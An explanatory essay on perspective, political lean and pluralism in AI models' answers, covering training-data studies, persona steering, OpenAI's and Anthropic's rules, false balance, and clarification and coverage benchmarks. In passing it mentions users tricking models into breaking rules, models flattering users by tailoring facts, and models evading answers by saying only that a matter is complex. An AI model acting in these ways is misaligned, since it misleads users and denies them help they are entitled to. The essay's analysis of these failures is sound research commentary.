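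The second is tuning, in which developers train the model on raters' judgments. Some raters have been workers in Kenya earning about a dollar an hour.

The system prompt can then give the model a name, a set of values and a way of speaking. Most companies keep their system prompts secret and instruct the model to conceal them, although outsiders have reconstructed several.

The application is the product through which people use the model. An interface that presents answers more confidently can change how much users rely on them, whether or not the answers are accurate.

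Finally, the dialogue changes the position the model answers from. A user can ask it to play a character, or trick it into breaking rules its developers trained it to follow.

At each layer, the model can behave differently from how its makers intend. For example, the C4 filter removed writing by those groups, which could have happened without anyone intending it.

Murray-Rust and colleagues accept the obvious objection that a model isn't a speaker, since it can't answer for its assertions and loses nothing if they are false. But they point out that people read its replies as assertions and act on them anyway. It seems right that one can ask where a reply comes from without supposing that the model is accountable for it, provided that the people who built and deployed the model are held responsible.

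Murray-Rust and colleagues also consider an ethical objection. Feminist thinkers developed these ideas to explain why listeners gave marginalised people too little credit, so it may seem wrong to use them on behalf of companies' models. They answer that they are using the ideas to criticise the models, which people give too much credit when companies present them as neutral. This reply is fair as long as nobody confuses a model's position with a standpoint in Harding's sense. People have to achieve a standpoint from within their own social situation, and Neuman observes that a model speaking as a poor woman does not risk eviction.

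Knowing what perspective an answer comes from doesn't show whether it is right. A model that gives the Earth's age as 6,000 years is wrong regardless of who trained it, and its answer is better described as an error than as an example of positionality. The claim that every answer comes from some perspective is also almost trivially true. It is more useful to ask which views a particular model expresses and how firmly, and answering that requires measurement.

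### What is in the training text

Early researchers gave models opinion surveys. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback agreed disproportionately with liberal, well-educated, high-income people, as Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) recount in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. In August 2024 Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 models and 100 American raters to estimate how many people would agree with everyday rules of conduct. Every model's estimates were closest to those of raters under 40 and raters without children. The pattern was less clear for income than for age. Eight models were closest to raters earning $75,000 to $100,000, but three, including GPT-4o, were closest to those earning $30,000 or less.

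These studies described models that developers have mostly replaced, and they didn't look at where the views came from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the publicly available training text of three small open models. They used other language models to sort samples of the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, and most were neutral.

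To find each model's own views, Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from European voting guides and collected 2,160 answers to each under varied wordings. They then correlated each model's support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules, with the support in the documents. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise and fall together exactly.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's views |
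|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, later and more filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3, example replies | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, preferred and rejected replies | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2, main text | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, main text | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The gap was widest in the tuning material, though less of that material was political. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the tuned versions. This suggests that tuning strengthened an existing lean, and that companies' later choices don't fully explain it.

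Each of these high correlations rests on only eight policies, and Pythia's could be due to chance. The main collections also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so OLMo's views would probably match Falcon's training text nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that changing the text would change the model.

The ratio also doesn't show how far the text departs from neutrality, because nobody has established what the right ratio would be. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what the text contains so that others can trace where a model's views may have come from, but they don't call for equal numbers.

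### How far a prompt moves the answers

A model's usual views may matter less if a company or user can easily change them. In May 2026 Bućan and colleagues tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, on 70 political statements. The models answered first without a persona and then under 12 system prompts, each describing a persona such as a moderate free-marketeer or a hardline authoritarian. Each model responded to every statement ten times under each condition, choosing from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for a total of 63,700 answers.

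The persona a model was given accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in economic views and 93 percent of the variation in social views. Differences between the models' overall averages accounted for 2.5 percent of the economic variation and 0.7 percent of the social, and differences in how models responded to the same persona accounted for 8 and 5 percent. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the models averaged about 56 without a persona and about 6 when given a hardline authoritarian persona.

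Personas account for a large share of the variation partly because Bućan and colleagues chose them from across the political range. In a 2026 study that Bućan and colleagues discuss, Sakhawat and colleagues kept the persona fixed, varied the wording of the questions, and found that the choice of model explained more than 90 percent of the variation. The two results are compatible because the share a factor explains depends on how much each factor varies in the experiment. For example, temperatures recorded in Oslo and Cairo on one January afternoon vary mostly by city, while temperatures recorded in Oslo and nearby Drammen all year vary mostly by season.

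Without a persona, all seven models gave answers on the progressive side of the social scale, and all but Grok gave answers on the economic left. Extreme right-wing economic personas moved the answers by 52 points on average and extreme left-wing ones by 38, because most models started on the left and had less distance to travel in that direction. The difference doesn't show that models are easier to push to the right, since they finished about 8 points from the left-wing extreme and 11 from the right-wing one.

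Some models were also more neutral than others when they had no persona. Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral answer 82 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite only 6 percent. But a paragraph of instructions giving Qwen a persona could remove this default neutrality, and its answers then moved further than those of almost any other model.

These results favour the view that models answer from a particular perspective over the claim that they already answer from none, though the designers of a political questionnaire choose what counts as its centre. The results also give Neuman some support, because the same model can express many outlooks on request. But playing a socialist and a libertarian in turn does not show that a model can judge fairly between them, and most of the models had a recognisable political lean when they were not given a persona.

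The results also make it harder to say that a model has a single position. Forced choices may exaggerate how easily a model's answers change, and Bućan and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary conversation changes them as much as a system prompt does. Still, whoever writes the system prompt seems to have more influence over a model's political answers than whoever chose the model. If a company writes the prompt by hand, users can hold the company to it. But software increasingly builds a profile of the user from past conversations and adjusts the model to fit, so the model may answer from a position that nobody wrote and that the user can't inspect.

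## How a system should answer when perspectives differ

A paragraph of instructions can move a model's political answers most of the way across the scale, so the people who build and deploy models have to decide how the models should answer. Telling a model to be truthful isn't enough, because several quite different replies to the same question can all be true.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her town should close its high street to cars. It could respond in at least eight ways.

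| Response | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Give one verdict | "Yes, it should." |
| Ask for the missing parameter | "Is there another route for through traffic?" |
| Answer conditionally | "If there is another route, closing it would probably help. If not, cars will fill the side streets." |
| Set out the reasonable views | "Supporters stress safety and clean air. Opponents stress trade and access for disabled people." |
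| Answer from a perspective the user names | "A shopkeeper who relies on passing drivers would probably say no." |
| Reflect how a population divides | "In the council's survey, 60 percent of residents were in favour." |
| State a view and own it | "I would close it. That puts safety ahead of convenience, a priority that comes from my training and that you may not share." |
| Decline to judge | "That is for the residents to decide." |

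A single verdict suits a question whose answer doesn't depend on perspective. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, an earlier version of its public rules for its models, OpenAI wanted plain answers to some moral questions, such as whether slavery should be legal, as well as to factual ones, such as whether the Earth is flat.

Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the first version of OpenAI's rules listed asking clarifying questions "when necessary" among the default behaviours. Conditional answers fit Boghossian's view that many questions are incomplete, since each "if" completes the question differently. OpenAI's 2025 rules include an example about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The recommended reply ends by suggesting adoption for someone who wants to give a needy dog a home, and a breeder for someone who needs, say, a hypoallergenic dog.

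Haraway's followers have the most reason to want a model to state a view as its own, because people can then question the view and whoever is responsible for it. Fewer people defend declining to answer. Fisher and colleagues include refusal among their ways to approximate neutrality, but under OpenAI's 2025 rules, refusing to discuss a divisive topic counts as endorsing the status quo. The model may still say it has no opinion if it offers to explain the opinions of others.

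### Three kinds of pluralism

The terms for the other three responses come from Sorensen and colleagues' *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Pluralistic alignment means building models that can represent people with different values, instead of training them toward one set of preferences.

Sorensen and colleagues call the set of all reasonable answers to a question the Overton window, a name that political commentators use for the range of policies the public finds acceptable. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the answers in this set, either as a list or combined in one reply. A model is steerable if it faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies. A model is distributional if its answers vary from one conversation to the next in the same proportions as the answers of some population.

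Suppose 60 percent of a town's residents want to close the high street, 30 percent want to keep it open, and 10 percent want to close it only at weekends. If 100 people ask an Overton-pluralistic model what to do, all of them read about all three options. If they ask a steerable model, each person gets the view they asked for. If they ask a distributional model, about 60 are told to close it, 30 to keep it open, and 10 to close it only at weekends.

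The distributional model would be useful to a researcher simulating a survey, but it would be poorly suited to giving advice, since each user sees one verdict and can't tell that it was selected at random. A model can avoid this by reporting the percentages, which are a factual claim that the user can check. The user would then know what other people think, but still wouldn't know whether those people are right. Neuman observes that strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just.

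Later researchers have extended these categories and tried to build models that fit them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, because developers steer the model towards one user's values. It also reports an argument that ordinary training already suits Overton pluralism, since longer replies typically include a few different views. Feng and colleagues built Modular Pluralism, a system in which a main model draws on models representing particular communities and another model merges the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several views without relying on other models.

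It is hard to measure whether such a model succeeds. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a language model to sort replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". This detects one-sided replies, but a reply labeled "both" may leave out a third view or give half its length to a view that deserves only a brief mention.

Steering is also hard to measure. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the idea to organisations that want a model to follow their own policies. It reports that in one area of decision-making, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process. For example, suppose a charity approves any expense that helps the people it serves. A model that approves claims under £100 and rejects the rest might decide every test claim correctly, but later reject a £300 wheelchair ramp.

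The most serious difficulty, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, is deciding what belongs in the window. They define the window by what is reasonable, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes it as "socially acceptable". A view can be reasonable without being socially acceptable. In the 1960s, primatologists generally accepted that males ran baboon troops, so a model that reported only accepted views would have left out the truth. Defining the window by reasonableness avoids this problem, but then someone has to judge which views are reasonable, and a user who sees only the finished list can't tell what that person excluded.

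### From a question to a response

None of the eight responses is right for every question, so a system needs a way to choose. A sensible procedure has four steps.

1. Identify what varies: the truth of the answer, people's access to it, their evidence, or their reasons for acting.
2. Separate out the invariant facts and state them plainly.
3. Find the parameter, and check whether the people who disagree would accept it as the parameter.
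4. Choose the response that leaves the user best able to get a correct answer or make a sound decision.

Here is how it works on five questions.

| Question | What stays the same | What varies | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the Earth? | The age | Only people's evidence and beliefs | One verdict |
| Is it legal to record this call? | What each state's law requires | The jurisdiction | Conditional answer, or ask |
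| Is nuclear power safe? | The risk, so far as anyone has measured it | How much risk a person accepts, and compared with what | State the risk, then answer conditionally |
| Should I move home to care for my mother? | Her medical needs, the money, who else can help | The asker's relationships, commitments and priorities | Ask, then advise on her own terms |
| Is abortion wrong? | The medical facts and the law in each place | Moral standards, with no agreement on which is correct | Set out the reasonable views |

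The Earth is 4.54 billion years old, and the system should say so to everyone. If a user asks what young-Earth creationists believe, it can report that they usually give an age of several thousand years. Wright's chef can likewise say what kosher rules forbid without following them. It would be a mistake for the system to give the creationist figure as the Earth's age because the user seemed religious.

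When asked about recording a phone call, the system can say that a New Yorker may record her own call with someone else in New York, but should get everyone's consent first if anyone on the line is in California. It can add that recording is generally legal anywhere in the country when everyone consents. That advice doesn't depend on where the callers are, and it may be enough for someone who only wants accurate notes of a meeting.

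The answer to "Is nuclear power safe?" depends on both the measured risk and the greatest risk a person will accept. Suppose living near a nuclear power station carries a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. Someone who accepts a risk of one in 100,000 will call it safe, and someone who accepts only one in ten million won't, though they agree on the figure. Some comparisons don't depend on how much risk a person will accept. For example, nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, even counting the Chernobyl disaster.

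People may also disagree about how to count harm. A technology that kills one person every year and a technology that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years cause the same number of deaths on average, but many people think the second is worse. Part of the disagreement is about r itself, because scientists aren't sure how much harm very low doses of radiation do. A good reply would separate this uncertainty from the question of how much risk is acceptable, since further research could reduce only the uncertainty.

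The answer to the question about the mother depends on the daughter, because her reasons are partly agent-relative, but some answers are still better than others. If her mother can't safely be alone at night and nobody else can stay, the daughter has a strong reason to go, or at least to arrange for someone who can. If her mother would hate to have her there, she has a reason not to go. The system should ask about these circumstances, check whether moving is the only option, and then tell her what her own priorities seem to favour.

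OpenAI's 2025 rules include a similar example, in which a user wonders whether a relationship is over. The model should help the user think about when the feelings changed, not announce that it is time to move on. This is sensible when the user has given no details. But if the daughter has described her situation at length and asks for a recommendation, another question about her feelings would be unhelpful.

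The moral question about abortion has no parameter that both sides accept. "Is abortion wrong according to Catholic teaching?" has an answer, but it leaves out what people disagree about, as Boghossian says of slavery and moral code M. The system can instead explain that people disagree about when a human life acquires moral standing, and about whether a woman must carry a pregnancy even if the fetus has that standing. It can argue for either side if the user asks, or report how a country's voters divide. It should also notice when someone isn't asking the moral question. If a pregnant woman asks whether she can legally have an abortion at ten weeks, the system should tell her the law where she is and leave out the ethical positions.

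### When to ask

Asking for the parameter can prevent a wrong answer, but it takes the user's time, and she may give up. Suppose a chatbot doesn't know where a caller is and guesses that one party's consent is enough to record a call. The guess is right 80 percent of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one is worth −4, because acting on the wrong answer could be a crime, the guess has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, which is no better than saying nothing.

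A conditional answer is slightly longer, so we assign it a value of 0.9. If the system asks a question before giving the right answer, the user has to do more work, so we assign that a value of 0.7. The last column shows what happens if an incorrect answer does no harm.

| Response | Value if a wrong answer is worth −4 | Value if a wrong answer is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ask, then answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
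| Answer conditionally | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth −L, and a conditional answer is worth 1 − c, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is greater than 1 − c/(1 + L). With L = 4 and c = 0.1, the system would have to be more than 98 percent sure before it guessed. The right answer on its own would always be worth more than the conditional answer, but below that threshold the conditional answer is the better choice because the system doesn't know which answer is right, much as the rescuer did best to block neither shaft.

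The figures are invented, but they suggest when each response will fail. A conditional answer gets worse as the number of possibilities grows. If it had to cover every pair of states, it might be worth only 0.5, and asking would be better. When a wrong answer is harmless, guessing is better than asking, which is why people get irritated when a chatbot asks three questions before suggesting a film.

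Context can also make a guess reliable enough to give as a direct answer. If the user has already said that she and the other person are in Albany, the chance of being right may rise to 99 percent, and the value of a direct answer to 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95. OpenAI's current rules are similar. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should cover all the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can and seek clarification as needed. He adds that it should use what it knows of the user's history without overgeneralising from it. A user who lives in California, for example, may be asking on behalf of her sister in New York.

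### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's 2025 rules divided questions into three groups under the heading "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

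OpenAI made an exception for "fundamental human rights violations", which the model should clearly call wrong. Its examples were genocide and slavery, and few people would dispute those. The exception is harder to apply to live disputes, because each side may accuse the other of violating human rights. Many opponents of abortion say it violates the right to life, and many opponents of abortion bans say the bans violate women's rights. Before the model can apply the exception, someone has to decide which moral questions are settled.

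In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept the default of approaching questions objectively, as Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

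This clarifies the earlier rules more than it changes them. The objectivity default was already one of the rules that only an explicit request could override, and Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. Some examples in the 2025 rules had the same weakness. One example of a question that deserves a plain "yes" was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

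A developer's power to change the default is more troubling. In another of the 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks what the model believes, it responds with arguments against the policy, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know why. The company wanted stronger protection against slanted third-party customisation where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT. Elsewhere, a user could think the developer's chosen perspective was the model's ordinary answer.

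Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document that shapes the training of its model, Claude. On contested political questions, Anthropic's approach resembles OpenAI's. It wants Claude to give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, as many professionals do with the public. Claude should still state facts plainly when the evidence is clear, even if some people will dislike them. The two companies' documents differ more in method. OpenAI relies mainly on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude might not always live up to the document's ideals, and OpenAI says much the same of its own models.

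Neither company simply follows public opinion. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how its models behaved in areas where values matter. It changed some of its rules as a result but did not adopt every proposal. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, so adopting every proposal would still not have meant following world opinion. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has also invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance struck in the 2026 rules.

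Users seldom ask for the verdicts that these rules discourage. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 percent included a request to be told whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information that could help them decide, such as where candidates stood on an issue. A company that worries only about endorsements would therefore miss most of the conversations in which a model could slant an answer, for instance through its choice of facts about a candidate.

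### False balance

A model that has learned to set out several views may do so even when only one deserves belief. This can lead to false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if informed people were evenly divided on it. A reply that gave geologists and young-Earth creationists equal space could be accurate in every sentence and still leave the reader thinking the Earth's age was in doubt.

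The 2025 rules are meant to prevent this. Under them, the model should not resort to "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. Elsewhere, it should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and to the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict. When Galileo defended Copernicanism, the evidence for it was stronger than its acceptance would suggest, and a model following the rule would have had to decide which mattered more. On questions of fact, evidence should matter more, because acceptance matters only as a sign that other people have found good evidence.

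The procedure offers a better defence, because the model answers the factual parts of a question before it describes any views. The system can accommodate people's different thresholds for accepting the risk of nuclear power without implying that coal is safer. It can also make the opposite error, by treating agreement among nearly all engineers about a reactor's risk as settling whether a town should accept that risk. Engineers have no special authority over how much danger other people should live with.

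It can be hard to tell which error a reply makes. OpenAI's recommended answer about dogs mentions that adoption can save a life, but treats the choice as a matter of what suits the owner. The company rejects a reply that presents adoption as the more ethical choice, because its moralising tone might alienate people with good reasons to use a breeder. Someone who believes that every dog bought from a breeder leaves another to die in a shelter would say that OpenAI has turned a moral question into one of taste. Part of that belief is factual, and a reply could include what is known about it. People disagree about whether the remaining question is a moral one, so no format is completely neutral.

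### Evasion by a system that could help

A different complaint is that setting out the views can be a polite way of refusing to answer. A model may have learned more medicine, law and philosophy than anyone its user could consult, yet say only that the matter is complex. Neuman warns that training can lead a model to adopt a calm, institutional tone, acknowledge every perspective and recommend compromise without deciding whose interests must give way. He also points out that one moderate answer may hide the incompatible values of several groups. If half of a town rates a plan 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 9, the average is 5, even though nobody gave it that rating.

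In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and one acceptable reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. This satisfies the request without telling the user anything, which may be intentional.

The complaint is fair when the model withholds a conclusion that the facts support. If the daughter asks whether her mother should be left alone after three falls in a month, "there are many perspectives" is a bad answer. The complaint is weaker for moral questions on which informed people remain divided. The model can still find a contradiction in the user's position, work out what each view implies for the case at hand, and say which arguments rest on factual mistakes, and with that help the user may not need the model's own opinion.

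A system also has a reason for reticence that doesn't depend on relativism. OpenAI's models interact with hundreds of millions of people. If a million of them ask one model about abortion and its opinion changes the minds of 2 percent, 20,000 people have moved in the same direction. A friend who gives her opinion persuades only a few people, and other friends persuade others of the opposite. If the model's opinion is wrong, the error spreads to far more people than a friend could reach. Someone who is sure that abortion has one correct moral answer can accept this argument, as long as she isn't equally sure that the model's answer is correct.

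But a model that talks to many people can also do widespread harm by staying silent, for example if a million people ask about a false medical belief and the model avoids correcting it. Scale is therefore a good reason to withhold a final judgment on contested values, but not to withhold facts or criticism of weak arguments.

### Fitting the person without flattering her

Several of the recommended responses give different people different answers. This is sycophantic only if the answer changes merely to please the asker. It isn't sycophantic to give a New Yorker and a Californian different answers about recording, because their states' laws differ. But a system that gave supporters of nuclear power a lower death toll than it gave opponents would be sycophantic, because the number of deaths doesn't depend on the reader's politics.

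One way to test for it is to change one thing at a time, for example by having the daughter accidentally reveal which answer she hopes for.

| | Her mother can manage alone | Her mother needs help every night |
|---|---|---|
| She hopes to hear "stay" | Staying is reasonable | Someone has to be there at night |
| She hopes to hear "go" | Staying is reasonable | Someone has to be there at night |

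The answer should change between the columns but not between the rows. The same test applies to an argument mid-conversation. The system should reconsider if she replies that her brother has offered to move in, but if she says only that she is disappointed, it should be kind and keep its answer.

The test is harder to apply when a person's hope reflects something relevant to the advice. The daughter may be hoping to hear "stay" because her mother was cruel to her. The system should ask why she feels as she does, and base its advice on the reason instead of the hope. Her values raise the same difficulty, because they should affect the advice, but she will also be pleased by advice that matches them. The 2026 rules, which Mowshowitz quotes, let the model consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. The system may help her reflect, but it must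 not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

Personalisation can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. If a model steers every answer towards a user's inferred values, a conservative and a liberal could get different accounts of the same facts about crime or taxes without either knowing. OpenAI's rule that users must ask explicitly for a perspective partly addresses this problem. It would also help if the model named the perspective in its reply. "A libertarian would oppose this law because..." shows the user that she has received one view among several, and she can ask for another.

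### What Nagel and Haraway would recommend

Nagel's method supports starting with the invariant facts and then explaining why the question looks different from each position. On nuclear power, a system following Nagel would describe the risk and then explain why people who agree about the risk can reach different verdicts, which is that they fear large accidents to different degrees. It would not invent an objective threshold, which would be what Nagel calls false objectification. In the daughter's case, it would count her attachment to her mother as a real reason, though strangers don't share it. On abortion, Nagel does not give up on moral argument, which suggests that the system should test the reasons on each side and not just list them.

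Haraway would probably be more suspicious of the list itself. Presenting a list as "all the reasonable views" amounts to claiming to see from everywhere, and it hides who drew up the list. Her position implies that the reply should include where the views come from and whom they leave out. On nuclear power, that might mean asking who measured the risk, and whether anyone consulted the people who mine the uranium or live beside the waste. She would object equally to a reply that only called every view valid, because it would take no position for which anyone could hold the model accountable.

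Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a proposal by Conti and Seele for applying this idea to AI products. Programmers would state their assumptions and political leanings, and a company would use these to write an "AI Positionality Statement" telling users which biases might remain. A general statement at the bottom of a web page would be easy to ignore, and a long one attached to every reply would be tiresome, especially for a question about the Earth's age. A short note is more useful when the perspective behind an answer affects its content. If a user in Kenya asks about the ethics of abortion and the model's arguments come mainly from American debates, the reply should include a note about this so that she can ask what Kenyan doctors, churches and women's groups have argued.

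## How AI systems do on such questions

A system can ask where a caller is, or give her a conditional answer, only if it detects that she left out her location. Recent tests suggest that models often miss such omissions and seldom ask about them even when they detect them. Other tests measure how many views a reply covers, how similar replies are to one another, and whether a model's answers change to match the user's politics.

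### Missing parameters

"Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. AmbigQA, a dataset from 2020, showed that more than half of the questions in a widely used collection were similarly ambiguous. SituatedQA followed in 2021 with questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them.

Such questions also appear in tests that were not designed to be ambiguous. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to search several standard question sets and classified between 16 and just over 50 percent of the questions as underspecified. Models did worse on these questions, but improved when the researchers added the missing details without changing the official answers. Some errors that looked like ignorance therefore came from misinterpreting the question.

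In May 2026 Su and Cardie, in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, up to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked to look for ambiguity, most of the models recognised an ambiguous question 60 to 80 percent of the time. When asked only to answer, even the models that requested clarification most often did so in only about 5 percent of cases. The recognition figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The low rate of clarification may understate how well they handled ambiguity, because Su and Cardie sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions. A reply that named all three Annies would have counted as an answer, although it would have served the user better than a question.

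In October 2026, Wen, Dong and colleagues tested newer systems called research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026). They first looked at how three junior researchers rephrased questions after an unsatisfactory report. The junior researchers had most often left out the scope of the question, such as a period, place or population. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from published test questions. The table gives the results for one set of questions, ResearchQA.

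| Agent | What the researchers removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | Scope | 1.7% | 5.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | Scope | 0.0% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| DR Tulu-8B | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
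| Tongyi DeepResearch | Scope | 0.0% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsil operation with a fine spray of the drug tranexamic acid. Without the words about tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the tests, the share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly. A user can therefore receive a well-sourced report on a question she didn't ask, with no warning.

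The table overstates how often the agents should have asked. Another question was about how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" made no difference to DR Tulu's score, so a clarifying question would have wasted the user's time. The scores also compare each report with the original question, which the agent never saw, so some drop in score was unavoidable. An agent also gets no direct credit for stating its assumption, which at least lets the user see that it guessed wrong.

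Developers can train models to ask more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for clarification before answering on 85.6 percent of a set of vague instructions. Because an agent could reach 100 percent by questioning every instruction, *CLEAT* also reports how often the agent made the right choice on vague and clear instructions together, which was 84 percent of the time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask.

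*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together usually assumed a meaning when the wording was ambiguous, rather than asking for clarification. Models sometimes asked where people hadn't. A wrong assumption does little harm when a partner can correct it a moment later, but it does much more when a research agent has already used up its searches on the wrong question.

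### How many views a reply covers

A reply is Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable view. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking people how well replies represented their views. They recruited 1,208 Americans and chose 60 questions about values, on topics such as politics, religion and family. Each participant answered three questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated replies from eight models from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"), and voted on at least ten views written by other participants.

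An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score for one question is

Coverage = (number of viewpoints the reply covers) / (number of viewpoints found)

and a model's overall score is its average over all the questions. On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. A reply that covered only the demand for stricter laws and a mixed position would score 2/6 = 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted score, which counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The same reply would get about 0.66, because 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws and 5 percent held the mixed position.

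The eight models, from 2024 and 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 after an adjustment for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 scored highest. A model that covered only one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.17, and all eight models together covered 0.69.

Replies can score 0.4 without leaving out 60 percent of the views, because a viewpoint can count as missing even when most of the group that holds it feels represented. If five people rate a reply 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, for example, the average is 3.2, which is too low for their viewpoint to count as covered. This may help explain why every model except DeepSeek V3 got a weighted score below 0.52, which a model would get by covering only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that ratings vary more in large groups, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether a reply expresses it.

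The score also depends on whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the people who propose viewpoints and the people who judge which are defensible help determine what a reply is scored against. Here both the views and the ratings came from Americans, so a reply could score well and still omit views that are common in Kenya. How researchers describe a view matters too. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) compares two versions of a dialogue system that shows people alternatives to their own position. One version placed each view on a single five-point scale, and the other recorded separate stances on five concepts. In simulations, only the second could show users every combination of concept and stance.

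Surveys of this size are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but each comparison replaced only one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in Gemini's predictions and seventh in people's ratings. The automated scores that Poole-Dayan and colleagues produced for GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro deserve caution for the same reason.

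### When every model gives the same answer

Someone who doubts one model's answer can ask another, but this helps less if all models answer alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 replies per request from each model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Identical replies score 1, while replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

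When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its replies was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Replies from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

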